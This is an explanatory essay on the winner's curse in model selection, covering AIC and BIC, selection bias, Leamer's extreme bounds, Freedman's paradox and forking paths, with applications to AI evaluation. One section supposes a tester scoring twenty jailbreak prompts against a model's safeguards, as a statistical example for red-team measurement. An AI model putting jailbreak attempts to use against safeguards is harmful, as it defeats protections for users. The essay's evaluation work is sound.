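# The winner's curse in automated specification search, and what safety evaluations of AI systems can borrow from its corrections

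## What a specification search is and why its best score misleads

A specification search means trying several statistical models on the same data and choosing among them by their results. It is routine in economics, transport planning and machine learning, and is increasingly automated. The best score is usually due partly to chance, so the model that achieved it does worse on new data. This effect is called the winner's curse, and it also affects AI safety tests that report the best or worst of many attempts.

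A hypothetical transport analyst has survey answers from 1,000 commuters, who each travel to work by train or car, and wants a model that predicts which they choose. The analyst tries twenty models, keeps the one that fits best, and then checks it against new groups of commuters from the same city. The model fits these groups less well, even though the analyst made no calculation errors and the city has not changed.

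Each of the twenty models has its own specification, meaning the choices that define a model before anyone estimates it. *Delphos* (Nova, Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) lists the usual choices while describing a program that learns by trial and reward to build such models. The analyst decides which variables to include, such as travel time or cost, and whether each enters as it stands, as a logarithm, or through a more flexible curve. A minute of travel can carry the same weight on the train as in the car, or a different one, and that weight can vary with a traveller's income or gender. The specification also covers which commuters to include in the sample.

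With three curves, two kinds of weight and three options for personal characteristics (none, income or gender), a variable can enter a specification in eighteen ways or be left out. Four such variables already allow 19 × 19 × 19 × 19 = 130,321 specifications, so a search of twenty is small by comparison.

Once the specification is settled, estimation finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the log of the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data. To calculate it, one takes the natural log of the probability the model gave to the mode each commuter used, then adds up the results. If the model gives the train a probability of 80 percent, a commuter who took the train contributes ln 0.8 = −0.22, and one who drove contributes ln 0.2 = −1.61. A total closer to zero means a better fit. A model that gave each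 mode a probability of 50 percent for every commuter would score 1,000 × ln 0.5, or about −693. Suppose the best of the twenty reaches −520.

The 1,000 commuters are the selection set, the data whose scores decide which candidate the analyst keeps. A held-out set is data that played no part in fitting or choosing the candidate. Nova and colleagues, for example, train their program on 80 percent of each dataset and score the resulting models on the other 20 percent. Inflation is the winner's score on the selection set minus its expected score on fresh data from the same source. If the commuter model averages −539 over many fresh groups of 1,000, its inflation is 19 points of log-likelihood. The definition uses an average because any single fresh group might happen to be easy to predict.

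Many published models never face such a check. Parady, Ory and Walker (2020), in *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, reviewed transport studies from 2014 to 2018. They found that 92 percent reported how well the model fitted and 64.6 percent drew policy-relevant inferences, but only 18.1 percent reported validation results.

### What the standard fit criteria correct

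Analysts have long known that raw log-likelihood favours large models. Adding a variable to a model can't lower its best attainable log-likelihood on the same data, even if the variable is irrelevant. Two common criteria therefore charge for size:

AIC = 2k − 2LL

BIC = k ln n − 2LL

LL is the log-likelihood at the estimated weights, k is the number of estimated parameters, n is the number of observations and ln is the natural logarithm. AIC stands for Akaike information criterion and BIC for Bayesian information criterion. Lower values are better on both.

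Suppose the winning commuter model has 12 parameters, and a simpler rival has 9 parameters and a log-likelihood of −524. The winner's AIC is 24 + 1,040 = 1,064 and the rival's is 18 + 1,048 = 1,066, so the winner is slightly better by AIC. BIC adds ln 1,000, about 6.9, per parameter instead of 2. This gives roughly 1,123 for the winner and 1,110 for the rival, so the rival is better by BIC.

BIC and AIC use different penalties because they have different aims. BIC approximates how probable the data are under a specification as a whole, before anyone knows its weights. AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict fresh data. A model with k estimated parameters has a higher log-likelihood on the data used to fit it than on fresh data, by about k on average when the sample is large and the model is reasonably correct. LL − k therefore estimates the log-likelihood on fresh data, and for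 the winner this estimate is −532.

But the winner actually averages −539. AIC's penalty covered the 12 parameters in the model the analyst kept, but not the search through the 19 models the analyst discarded. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) explains that such criteria give a nearly unbiased estimate for a given model in large samples, but that selection biases the estimate for the chosen model. The bias is small with few candidates, but with very many the procedure can overfit badly. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) likewise concludes that AIC works when an analyst compares a few models but tends to admit superfluous terms when the pool is large.

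### Where the winner's curse got its name

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil business. According to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, it first appeared in a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on bidding for drilling rights. The three were engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wanted to know why leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so poorly.

In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) explains this with an auction. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each relies on its own expert's estimate, and these estimates are right on average but vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, so the winning estimate is probably too high even though no expert was biased. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a bidder who beats fifty others should feel "ill", because the overestimate tends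 to grow with the number of rivals.

Thaler describes a classroom experiment in which the winner's curse appeared even though bidders underestimated the value on average. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Thaler separates two forms of the curse. In one, the winner loses money. In the milder one, the prize is worth less than the winner's estimate, so the winner can make a profit and still be disappointed. The milder form carries over to model selection. The commuter model may well be the best of the twenty, but its score of −520 overstates how good it is.

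The winner's curse can arise without an auction. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when a single decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, its true value should be expected to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They named this the optimizer's curse. The expected shortfall shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, though more slowly than the original article reported, as Smith and Winkler (2007) acknowledged in a correction.

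It still makes sense to pick the option with the highest estimate. A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), attributes the error to the naive estimate of what that option will yield, not to the choice itself. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) notes that the bias is often negligible when one model is much better than the rest. The bias is a concern when there are many candidates of similar quality and their scores are noisy.

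### Three reasons why a winner disappoints

A model may do worse on new data than on old because it was selected for a lucky score, because its parameters were overfitted, or because the data changed. People often call all three overfitting, but they have different remedies.

Selection luck is the winner's curse in the strict sense. Every measured score combines quality and noise, so choosing the highest score favours candidates whose noise happened to raise their scores. This requires at least two candidates, but it can happen even when nothing is fitted.

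Overfitted parameters, by contrast, can inflate the score of a model that had no competitors. Even if the analyst had chosen a single specification before seeing the data, estimation would still have fitted its weights partly to the quirks of those 1,000 commuters. In the example, this overfitting accounts for about 12 of the 19 points of inflation. AIC removes those 12, but the other 7 come from selection luck.

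In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) isolate the two with an experiment. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each and trained a classifier on every one. Then they adjusted the classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error. Cross-validation fits a model on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and rotates the parts. Since each score came from points outside the fit, overfitting the parameters could not inflate it. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error, which they could compute because they had made the data, fell for some 30 to 40 steps and then began to climb. By then the search was tuning the settings to random quirks of the sample. Selection can therefore overstate the winner's score and, if pushed far enough, also pick a worse model.

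A model can also perform worse because the data have changed. If the analyst applies the commuter model to another city, or uses it after a steep rise in fares, it may fail because people choose differently. The definition of inflation excludes this kind of failure because it requires fresh data from the same source. In practice, the cause of a drop in performance is rarely clear. Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2024) found in *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data* that a model that allowed for overlap between routes fitted the base period better but brought no clear improvement in prediction. Any of the three causes could produce that result.

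Comparing many models can sometimes show whether selection luck explains a drop in accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. If the drop had come from selection luck, after years of tuning models against the old test images, the later models should have lost the most because they had seen the most tuning, but they tended to lose less. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4 to 95.5 percent and a much weaker one from 88.5 to 77.5, while the ranking of models hardly changed.

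Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) revised even that diagnosis in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. They traced much of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched new images to old ones. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The replication was a careful attempt to draw new data from the same source, but it drew from a different one, so not every shortfall on new data should be read as evidence of selection luck.

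Errors in the scoring method can also inflate the best score. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. A common evaluation method, which uses a predictive model to fill in unobserved employment outcomes, still estimated gains of around 60 percent. Splitting the data, so that one part is used to choose the rule and another to evaluate it, removes the contribution of noise but not the errors that the predictive models on both sides share. The search also favors rules that benefit from those shared errors. Bastani and colleagues count this as a winner's curse, but it seems more useful to distinguish it from selection luck, because fresh data won't reveal it if the same faulty method does the scoring.

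### The same arithmetic in a safety report

The argument also applies to candidates other than models of commuters, such as a prompt, a checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some point in its training) or a mitigation (a measure that should make a model safer). *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) assumes little more than a fixed number of candidates, each with its own true average, all scored on one shared series of independent observations. Under these assumptions, the winner's measured score is biased upward. The premium from selection is greatest when the candidates are tied and vanishes when there is only one.

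Suppose a tester writes twenty jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards and tries each on 100 harmful requests. A prompt's attack success rate is the share of requests on which it works. If every prompt has a true rate of 10 percent, the highest of the twenty measured rates will almost certainly be above 10 percent and the lowest below it. Reporting the highest rate makes that prompt look more dangerous than it is. Similarly, if a developer tries twenty equally good mitigations and reports the one with the lowest attack success rate, the model will look safer than it is.

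Real attackers may make requests quite unlike the tester's hundred, which would be a case of changed data. But the tester wrote the prompts beforehand and fitted no parameters to the requests, so an AIC-type penalty has nothing to correct. Any expected drop in the top prompt's score on fresh requests from the same source is therefore due to selection luck.

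## How much the best of many noisy scores overstates

In the jailbreak example, all twenty prompts had a true attack success rate of 10 percent, so the top prompt's lead was pure luck. The size of such a lead depends on how noisy each measured rate is and how many prompts are tested.

A rate measured on n requests has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. With p = 0.1 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Suppose for now that each prompt is tested on its own random sample of 100 requests, so that the sampling errors are independent across prompts.

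### Equally good candidates

Let N candidates have the same true score μ, and let e be the standard error of each measured score. A measured score is then roughly μ + eZ, where Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidate with the largest draw wins. On fresh data it scores μ on average, so

inflation = e × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows where m(N) comes from. If one draw falls below z with probability F(z), then all N independent draws do so with probability F(z) multiplied by itself N times. This gives the full distribution of the maximum, and m(N) is its mean.

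The table applies the formula to a test where every candidate's true score is 50 percent, which is where the standard error is largest.

| Candidates (N) | m(N) | Inflation with 100 items (points) | Inflation with 400 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 | 8.1 |

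Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 4 to 16 candidates adds 0.74 to m(N), and going from 16 to 100 adds another 0.74. Even if all 130,321 specifications in the commuter example were equally good and had independent errors, m(N) would only be about 4.4. A common shortcut, √(2 ln N), overestimates m(N) for small searches. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates instead of the correct 1.03.

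More test items help faster, because the standard error falls with the square root of their number. Four times the items halves the inflation.

For the twenty jailbreak prompts, m(20) is 1.87, so the formula predicts an inflation of 3 × 1.87 = 5.6 points. The highest measured rate should average about 15.6 percent and the lowest about 4.4 percent. An exact calculation, which counts successes in whole numbers, gives 15.9 and 4.8 percent, so the normal approximation is decent here.

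The formula is a poor approximation near the ends of the scale. If every prompt worked on only 1 percent of requests, the formula would put the lowest of the twenty measured rates at −0.9 percent, but the lowest would almost always be zero. The highest would average 3.2 percent, slightly above the 2.9 percent the formula gives.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, found the same problem near the top of the accuracy scale. They took three groups of eight classifiers, all more than 95 percent accurate, and scored each classifier on eight items. A model based on the normal distribution predicted that the best score in each group would overstate accuracy by 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual overstatement was only 2.1 to 2.4 points.

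They also proved an upper bound that doesn't assume normal errors. If the errors are independent and have the same standard error e, the average inflation can't exceed e × √((N − 1)/2). With 4 candidates the bound is 1.22e, not far above the normal value of 1.03e. With 100 candidates the bound is 7.0e and the normal value is 2.5e, so the bound is too loose to use as a prediction.

The formula does well in the middle of the scale. Viakhirev and colleagues tested one language model in eight configurations, which differed in how randomly the model chose its words, whether the prompt contained worked examples and whether the model reasoned step by step. They treated each configuration's score on 4,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro as its true accuracy, then drew small tests from those questions 20,000 times. When each configuration had its own eight questions, the standard error was about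 17 points. Since m(8) is 1.42, the formula predicts that the largest of the eight errors will average 24.2 points, and the observed average was 24.1.

### Real differences between candidates

The winner's inflation equals the largest error only if the candidates are equally good. Usually some are better than others, so a candidate can win because it is better, even if its error isn't the largest.

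Suppose the true scores vary around their average with standard deviation s. The measured scores then vary more, with standard deviation √(s² + e²), because noise adds to the real differences. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is √(s² + e²) × m(N). If both the true scores and the errors follow normal curves, the real part of that lead is on average

real lead = measured lead × s²/(s² + e²)

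The fraction is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. Hu and Tang identify this as the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. It is also the basis of shrinkage, which pulls an extreme score toward the group average.

If sixteen equally good prompts are each scored with a standard error of 5 points, the winner's score is inflated by 8.8 points, as in the table. If their true scores instead have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's measured lead over the average is 7.07 × 1.77 = 12.5 points. Half of that lead is real, so the inflation is about 6.2 points. If the standard deviation of the true scores is 10 points, the measured lead is 19.7 points, four-fifths of it is real, and the inflation falls to 3.9 points. So a large lead over the other candidates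 isn't in itself a sign of large inflation.

In the MMLU-Pro experiment, real differences between the eight configurations reduced the inflation only slightly, from 24.1 points to 21.4, because eight questions are too few to tell good configurations from bad ones.

Smith and Winkler's corrected table shows that the inflation shrinks quickly as the gaps between candidates widen. For three candidates with equally spaced true scores, it is 0.85 standard errors when the candidates are tied, 0.54 when neighbours are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. At a spacing of three standard errors, the best candidate wins 98 percent of the time, and if the standard error is 5 points, the inflation is about a third of a point.

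The more candidates compete, the larger the gap must be before the curse is negligible. McLatchie and Vehtari simulated datasets of 100 observations in which only one of the available variables predicted the outcome, and compared models with one variable each. With two candidates, the selection bias was negligible however weak that variable was. With 100 candidates, the bias became negligible only once the variable's true weight rose above about 0.3, enough to explain roughly 9 percent of the variation in the outcome.

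### Errors that candidates share

Testers normally run all candidates on the same items. If those items happen to be easy, every score goes up together and the winner stays the same. Only error specific to each candidate can make one win by luck.

Ben-Haim reproduces an example from the original article on the optimizer's curse. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by one unit. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the larger estimate overstates by half a unit on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. Negative correlation between the errors makes the curse worse.

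If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the candidate-specific part has a standard deviation of e√(1 − r). For equally good candidates the formula becomes

inflation = e × √(1 − r) × m(N)

A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the inflation.

Viakhirev and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Pro experiment with the same total of 64 questions, but put all 64 to every configuration. The standard error fell to 6 points. At that level, the formula for independent errors predicts a largest error of 8.5 points, but the measured figure was 5.15, about what a correlation of 0.64 between the errors would produce. After allowing for real differences between configurations, the winner's score was inflated by 3.5 points, compared with 21.4 when each configuration had its own eight questions. Much of that improvement came from asking each configuration more questions.

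Viakhirev and colleagues themselves report 3.1 points, because they compare the winner's score with the true score of the best configuration, which didn't always win. Comparing the winner's score with the winner's own true score always gives a figure at least as large. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the literature uses both definitions.

Scoring all candidates on the same questions reduces the average inflation of the winner's score, but it doesn't make that score any more certain. If the 64 questions are unusually easy, they raise every candidate's score, so comparing the candidates won't reveal that the winner's is too high.

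### A measurement with up to 100 prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured the inflation for two small language models on three text-classification tasks, varying the number of candidate prompts from 1 to 100 and the number of test items from 20 to 200. Inflation grew with the number of prompts and fell roughly with the square root of the number of items, as the formula predicts. With 100 prompts and 100 items, it reached 8.8 percentage points on Subj, a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

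For 100 equally good candidates with independent errors, the formula gives an overstatement of at most 2.51 × 5 = 12.5 points. Real differences between candidates and correlated errors should both reduce this, and a correlation of 0.5 alone would reduce it to 8.9 points.

The study estimates that its pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, yet it also describes correlation as raising the bias above the independent case, which seems backwards. The effective number also can't simply replace N in the formula, since even four independent prompts would give an inflation of only about 5 points. The way the study counts independent prompts may explain part of the discrepancy. One of its two methods measures how far the scores move together, and would give about 4 for 100 prompts with a correlation of 0.5. But the movement they share doesn't affect which prompt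 wins, and chance differences among the 100 prompts can still inflate the best score substantially.

Prompts written by a language model were much less varied than the rest. On average, each added 0.02 to 0.04 to the effective number, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for each handwritten or paraphrased prompt. The raw number of candidates may therefore be an especially poor guide to the inflation in an automated search.

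### Why AIC charges one unit per parameter

AIC's penalty for overfitting covers two effects of equal size. For a correct model with a single weight, let z be the error in the estimated weight divided by its standard error. In a large sample, z is approximately standard normal, so z² averages about 1.

Near its peak, the log-likelihood curve is close to a parabola. On the original data, it peaks at the estimated weight by construction and is z²/2 lower at the true weight. Fitting noise therefore raises the log-likelihood by half a unit on average. On a fresh sample of the same size, the expected log-likelihood peaks at the true weight and is z²/2 lower at the estimated weight, another half unit on average.

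Estimating k parameters raises the score on the original data by k/2 and lowers the score on fresh data by k/2. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) derives the AIC from these two effects, which together make up its penalty of k. For the commuter model's 12 parameters, estimation adds about 6 points to the original score and takes about 6 away from the fresh one.

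Real models are never exactly correct, so the penalty is approximate. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) acknowledges this about its own correction, which uses the k/2 gain on the original data, but finds that the correction works well in practice.

### The best of 100 useless variables

The derivation assumes that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data. Suppose instead that the analyst has 100 regressors (variables that might help predict the outcome) and adds the one that raises the log-likelihood most. All 100 are in fact useless and uncorrelated with one another.

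Suppose 100 candidate regressors all have a true weight of zero. Adding one raises the log-likelihood by z²/2, where z is its estimated weight divided by its standard error. This gain averages 0.5 for a regressor chosen in advance. But the largest of 100 independent values of z² averages about 7.7, so the best-scoring regressor raises the log-likelihood by about 3.85 on average. Because its true weight is zero, using its estimated weight on fresh data lowers the log-likelihood by about 3.85 on average. The original sample therefore overstates the regressor's contribution to the log-likelihood by about 7.7, while AIC subtracts only 1 for the added regressor.

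After that penalty, the larger model still looks 2.85 units better. The AIC scale doubles this difference, so the model's AIC improves by 5.7 points even though its predictions have become worse.

AIC accepts any regressor whose z² is above 2. A useless regressor passes that test 16 percent of the time, so about 16 of the 100 useless regressors would pass, and the chance that none would is below one in ten million. BIC is stricter. With 1,000 observations, its penalty is 3.45 units of log-likelihood per parameter, but at least one of the 100 would still pass in about 58 percent of searches.

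AIC accepts a useless regressor just as often in a large sample as in a small one. The regressor's gain depends on z, whose distribution is the same with 1,000 observations as with 100,000. The damage per observation is tiny in the larger sample, but AIC compares totals. If the regressors are correlated with one another, as variables in real datasets usually are, the best of them gains less, for the same reason that shared test items reduce score inflation.

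A fair penalty would count the search as well as the parameters. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) uses the effective number of parameters, defined to match the gap between a method's fit to old data and its fit to new data. Tibshirani cites a 1998 result by Ye that, when the best k are chosen from N useless, uncorrelated regressors, this number equals the expected sum of the k largest of N independent values of z². For the best 1 of 100, that is the 7.7 above.

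Searching can also add many effective parameters when some variables do matter. In a simulation with 20 observations and 10 variables, Tibshirani searched for the best-fitting subset. When the chosen models contained just under three variables on average, they had about nine effective parameters.

The lasso selects variables while shrinking their weights toward zero. Its effective number of parameters equals the average number of variables it keeps, because the shrinkage exactly offsets the effective parameters added by the search.

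## Specification search and forking paths in economics and psychology

Searching inflates the estimates in a model as well as its fit. In economics and psychology, the main result is often one weight in the model, such as the effect of fares on travel choices, reported with a standard error and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero if the true effect were zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5 percent. The standard error and p-value are valid only if the analyst would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

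### Leamer's objection

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, pointed out that economists usually fit many models, perhaps thousands, and report the one or several they find pleasing. Leamer argued that the concepts of traditional statistical theory "utterly lose their meaning" after such a search.

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if the analyst drew new samples and fitted the same specification to each. Suppose the commuter analyst tries twenty specifications and reports the cost weight from the best one. In another sample, a different specification might have been best and given a different cost weight. The reported standard error leaves out that variation. If the analyst also preferred specifications with a large cost effect, the estimate is probably too large.

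Leamer describes a researcher who expects a positive coefficient, gets a negative one, and adds another variable that turns it positive. The final regression looks like evidence for the researcher's view, but the researcher would never have kept a negative result. Leamer thought a result found this way should meet a higher standard than usual.

His 1978 book, *Specification Searches*, had already distinguished six kinds of search. The commuter survey can illustrate each of them.

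| Kind of search | What the analyst is looking for | Commuter example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-testing | The better of several theories | Do people weigh time against cost, or follow habit? |
| Interpretive | Restrictions that sharpen a noisy estimate | Force a minute to count equally by train and car |
| Simplification | A smaller model that works nearly as well | Drop variables with little effect |
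| Proxy | The best available measure of a concept | Use income or home value to measure wealth |
| Data-selection | The right observations | Leave out people who sometimes work from home |
| Post-data model construction | A new explanation for odd results | Add rainfall after seeing strange choices on wet days |

Post-data model construction is especially hard to correct for because nobody listed the new explanation beforehand. If the data suggested rainfall as an explanation, for example, the same data can't independently test it.

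Even an analyst who runs only one regression can report a standard error that is too small. Leamer splits the uncertainty in an estimate into sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and misspecification error, which doesn't. He imagines a room of volunteers measuring the width of a coin with rulers. Adding three more rooms halves the standard error but doesn't reduce the error from the rulers themselves. In a study without random assignment, an omitted variable can bias the estimate in the same way, and the data contain no information about the size of that bias.

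### Extreme bounds

Leamer's remedy was to report how much an estimate varies across a set of defensible specifications. The researcher first divides the variables into important ones, which every model must include, and doubtful ones, which a model may omit or combine in any linear way. The researcher then finds the smallest and largest estimates that any such model can produce. A conclusion is sturdy if both ends of this range support it; otherwise, Leamer calls it fragile.

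He tried this on murder rates in 44 American states in 1950. A regression with all the variables implied that each execution deterred about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. He then asked what five researchers with different views of crime could have found. Negative numbers in the table mean fewer murders per execution.

| Researcher's view | Variables always included | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
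|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 | 4.10 |

The right winger and the rational maximizer would both find that executions deter murder, no matter how they handled the doubtful variables. For the other three, the finding depended on how they handled those variables, and Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe.

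The test is harder to pass for researchers with the bleeding-heart or crime-of-passion view, who treat the probability of execution as doubtful and so allow models that omit it. Their range of estimates therefore includes zero before anyone looks at the data. The eye-for-an-eye result is more informative, because the probability of execution stays in every model and the range still crosses zero.

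Critics objected that the bounds added little. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* showed that they are functions of the F-statistic, a standard measure of how much fit a regression loses when a group of variables is removed. It also found the method arbitrary in much the same way as the selective reporting it was supposed to replace. The murder example supports this criticism, since the answer depends on who sorts the variables. Unlike the single estimate of 13, though, the table shows that dependence.

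### What screening does to significance

In 1983 Michael Lovell, another economist, proposed a rule of thumb for discounting significance after a search. If an analyst picks the best k of c candidate variables and one of them appears significant at level a, its actual significance level is roughly

1 − (1 − a)^(c/k)

The rule treats each chosen variable as the best of c/k candidates. When two variables are chosen from twenty, an apparent significance level of 5 percent is really 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. To reach a true 5 percent, each variable would have to pass at about 0.5 percent. The rule assumes that the candidates are uncorrelated, so it can be too severe when many of them measure nearly the same thing.

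The same year, the statistician David Freedman published a simulation that has become a standard warning. He generated 100 observations of an outcome and 50 variables, all of them pure noise, and regressed the outcome on all 50. He then reran the regression on the same data with only the variables whose p-values were below 25 percent.

Freedman repeated this ten times, and Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times. The first regression explained half of the variation in the outcome on average, as expected from 50 unrelated variables and 100 observations. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the same figure. The test of whether the variables jointly explain anything correctly showed no evidence that they did, with an average p-value of 0.50. After screening, the model explained only 31 percent of the variation, but the average p-value fell to 0.011 because the second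 test treated the surviving variables as if they had been chosen in advance.

Screening also makes confidence intervals unreliable. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2010) applied stepwise selection, a common automatic procedure, to 20 useless variables and 40 observations. The procedure added and removed variables using a p-value threshold of 15 percent, the default in a widely used statistics package. A 95 percent interval should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, but the intervals for the selected variables contained it only 41.9 percent of the time. With a threshold of 5 percent, they would never have contained it, because a useless variable would enter the model only when its interval excluded zero, the true value.

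Selection also inflates estimates of real but weak effects. Lukacs and colleagues gave one variable a true weight of 0.05. When stepwise selection kept that variable, its estimated weight averaged 0.168, because the procedure kept it only when the sample happened to exaggerate its effect. They stress that the problem comes from picking a single best model from a small sample and drawing inferences from it alone, and that most other selection methods would have the same problem.

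### Four ordinary liberties

Psychologists usually run experiments, so they have less reason to search over control variables, but they still have many decisions to make. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments with no true effect and 20 people in each condition, and counted how often a researcher could find a significant result by taking four common liberties. Without them, the rate should be 5 percent.

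| What the researcher is free to do | Significant results (percent) |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5 |
| Add 10 people per condition if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7 |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7 |
| Run three conditions and choose which to compare | 12.6 |
| Outcomes and sample size together | 14.4 |
| Outcomes, sample size and gender together | 30.9 |
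| All four together | 60.7 |

Together, the four choices give a false-positive rate much higher than the roughly 36 percent expected if each produced its false positives independently, because the options for each choice can be combined with the options for the others. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons of conditions make 72 possible analyses. Many of these overlap heavily, but together they yield as many false positives as 18 independent tests would.

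The simulation counts a success whenever any analysis gives a significant result, so it describes a researcher who uses every liberty it includes. It doesn't estimate how many published findings are false. But Simmons and colleagues left out several common liberties, such as excluding some participants. They also found that checking the results more often raises the false-positive rate. A researcher who starts with 10 people per condition, tests again each time one more is added to each condition and stops at 50 will find a significant effect 22 percent of the time, even when no effect exists.

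To show that flexible analysis could produce a false positive with real data, they ran an experiment in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the age of the students' fathers, those who had heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. Since a song can't change anyone's date of birth, the result had to be a false positive.

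They proposed disclosure as the solution. Authors would decide in advance when to stop collecting data, list every variable and condition, and show the results without any exclusions or control variables. In a later review, Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) describe the improvements in psychology since then as dramatic.

### Forking paths without fishing

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains that these problems can affect even a researcher who ran only one analysis, if that researcher would have run a different analysis on different data.

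Suppose a treatment has no effect on men or women. A researcher looks at the averages, notices a larger difference among women, thinks of a good reason why women should respond more, and tests only them. If the difference had been larger among men, the researcher would have tested men instead. Either group could have produced a false positive, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 percent. A complete record of the analyses would not reveal the problem, because the researcher ran only one test.

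One of Gelman and Loken's examples is Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius's 2013 study of the menstrual cycle and voting, which reported that ovulation made single women more likely to vote for Barack Obama and married women more likely to vote for Mitt Romney. The theory behind the study linked political attitudes to reproductive goals. Gelman and Loken argue that this theory could also have explained a shift in the same direction among all women, or even the reverse of the reported pattern. Either result would have called for a different test and still looked like confirmation of the theory.

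Gelman and Loken argue that analyses researchers never ran still matter, because a p-value is a statement about data that never occurred. Anyone who reports one therefore has to consider how they would have analysed those data. Gelman and Loken believe researchers who say they did not try test after test, and they do not object to refining a hypothesis after seeing the data, which they do themselves. They think the problem is minor when effects are large and measurements precise. They object to taking the p-value at face value when effects are small and measurements noisy.

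### The case for searching

Some econometricians think this criticism applies to bad searches and that good ones are indispensable. David Hendry and others linked to the London School of Economics developed a method called general-to-specific modelling. The analyst starts with a model that contains every candidate variable, checks that it meets its statistical assumptions, and removes variables that contribute little. Each smaller model must explain the data about as well as the original.

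The starting point matters because it makes the smaller models comparable and lets the analyst count the tests, and so calculate in advance how many useless variables will survive on average. With 50 useless variables, that average is 12.5 at Freedman's threshold of 25 percent, but only 0.5 at a threshold of 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one gets through, and a strict threshold will also throw out some weak variables that matter.

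Hoover and Perez (1999), in *Data mining reconsidered*, turned the method into an algorithm and tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets from each of nine models patterned after Lovell's earlier study of data mining. They knew which variables had generated the data, so they could check how often the algorithm recovered them. It sometimes failed, but they concluded that it clearly outperformed the search methods Lovell had examined.

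Other econometricians disagreed about how much credit the algorithm deserved. Hendry and Krolzig (1999), in *Improving on 'Data Mining Reconsidered'*, welcomed the results and discussed refinements. Hansen (1999), in *Discussion of 'Data Mining Reconsidered'*, offered numerical evidence that simple information criteria, the family that includes AIC and BIC, did at least as well. So the simulations show that a disciplined search can find the right model, but they are weaker evidence that this particular algorithm is necessary.

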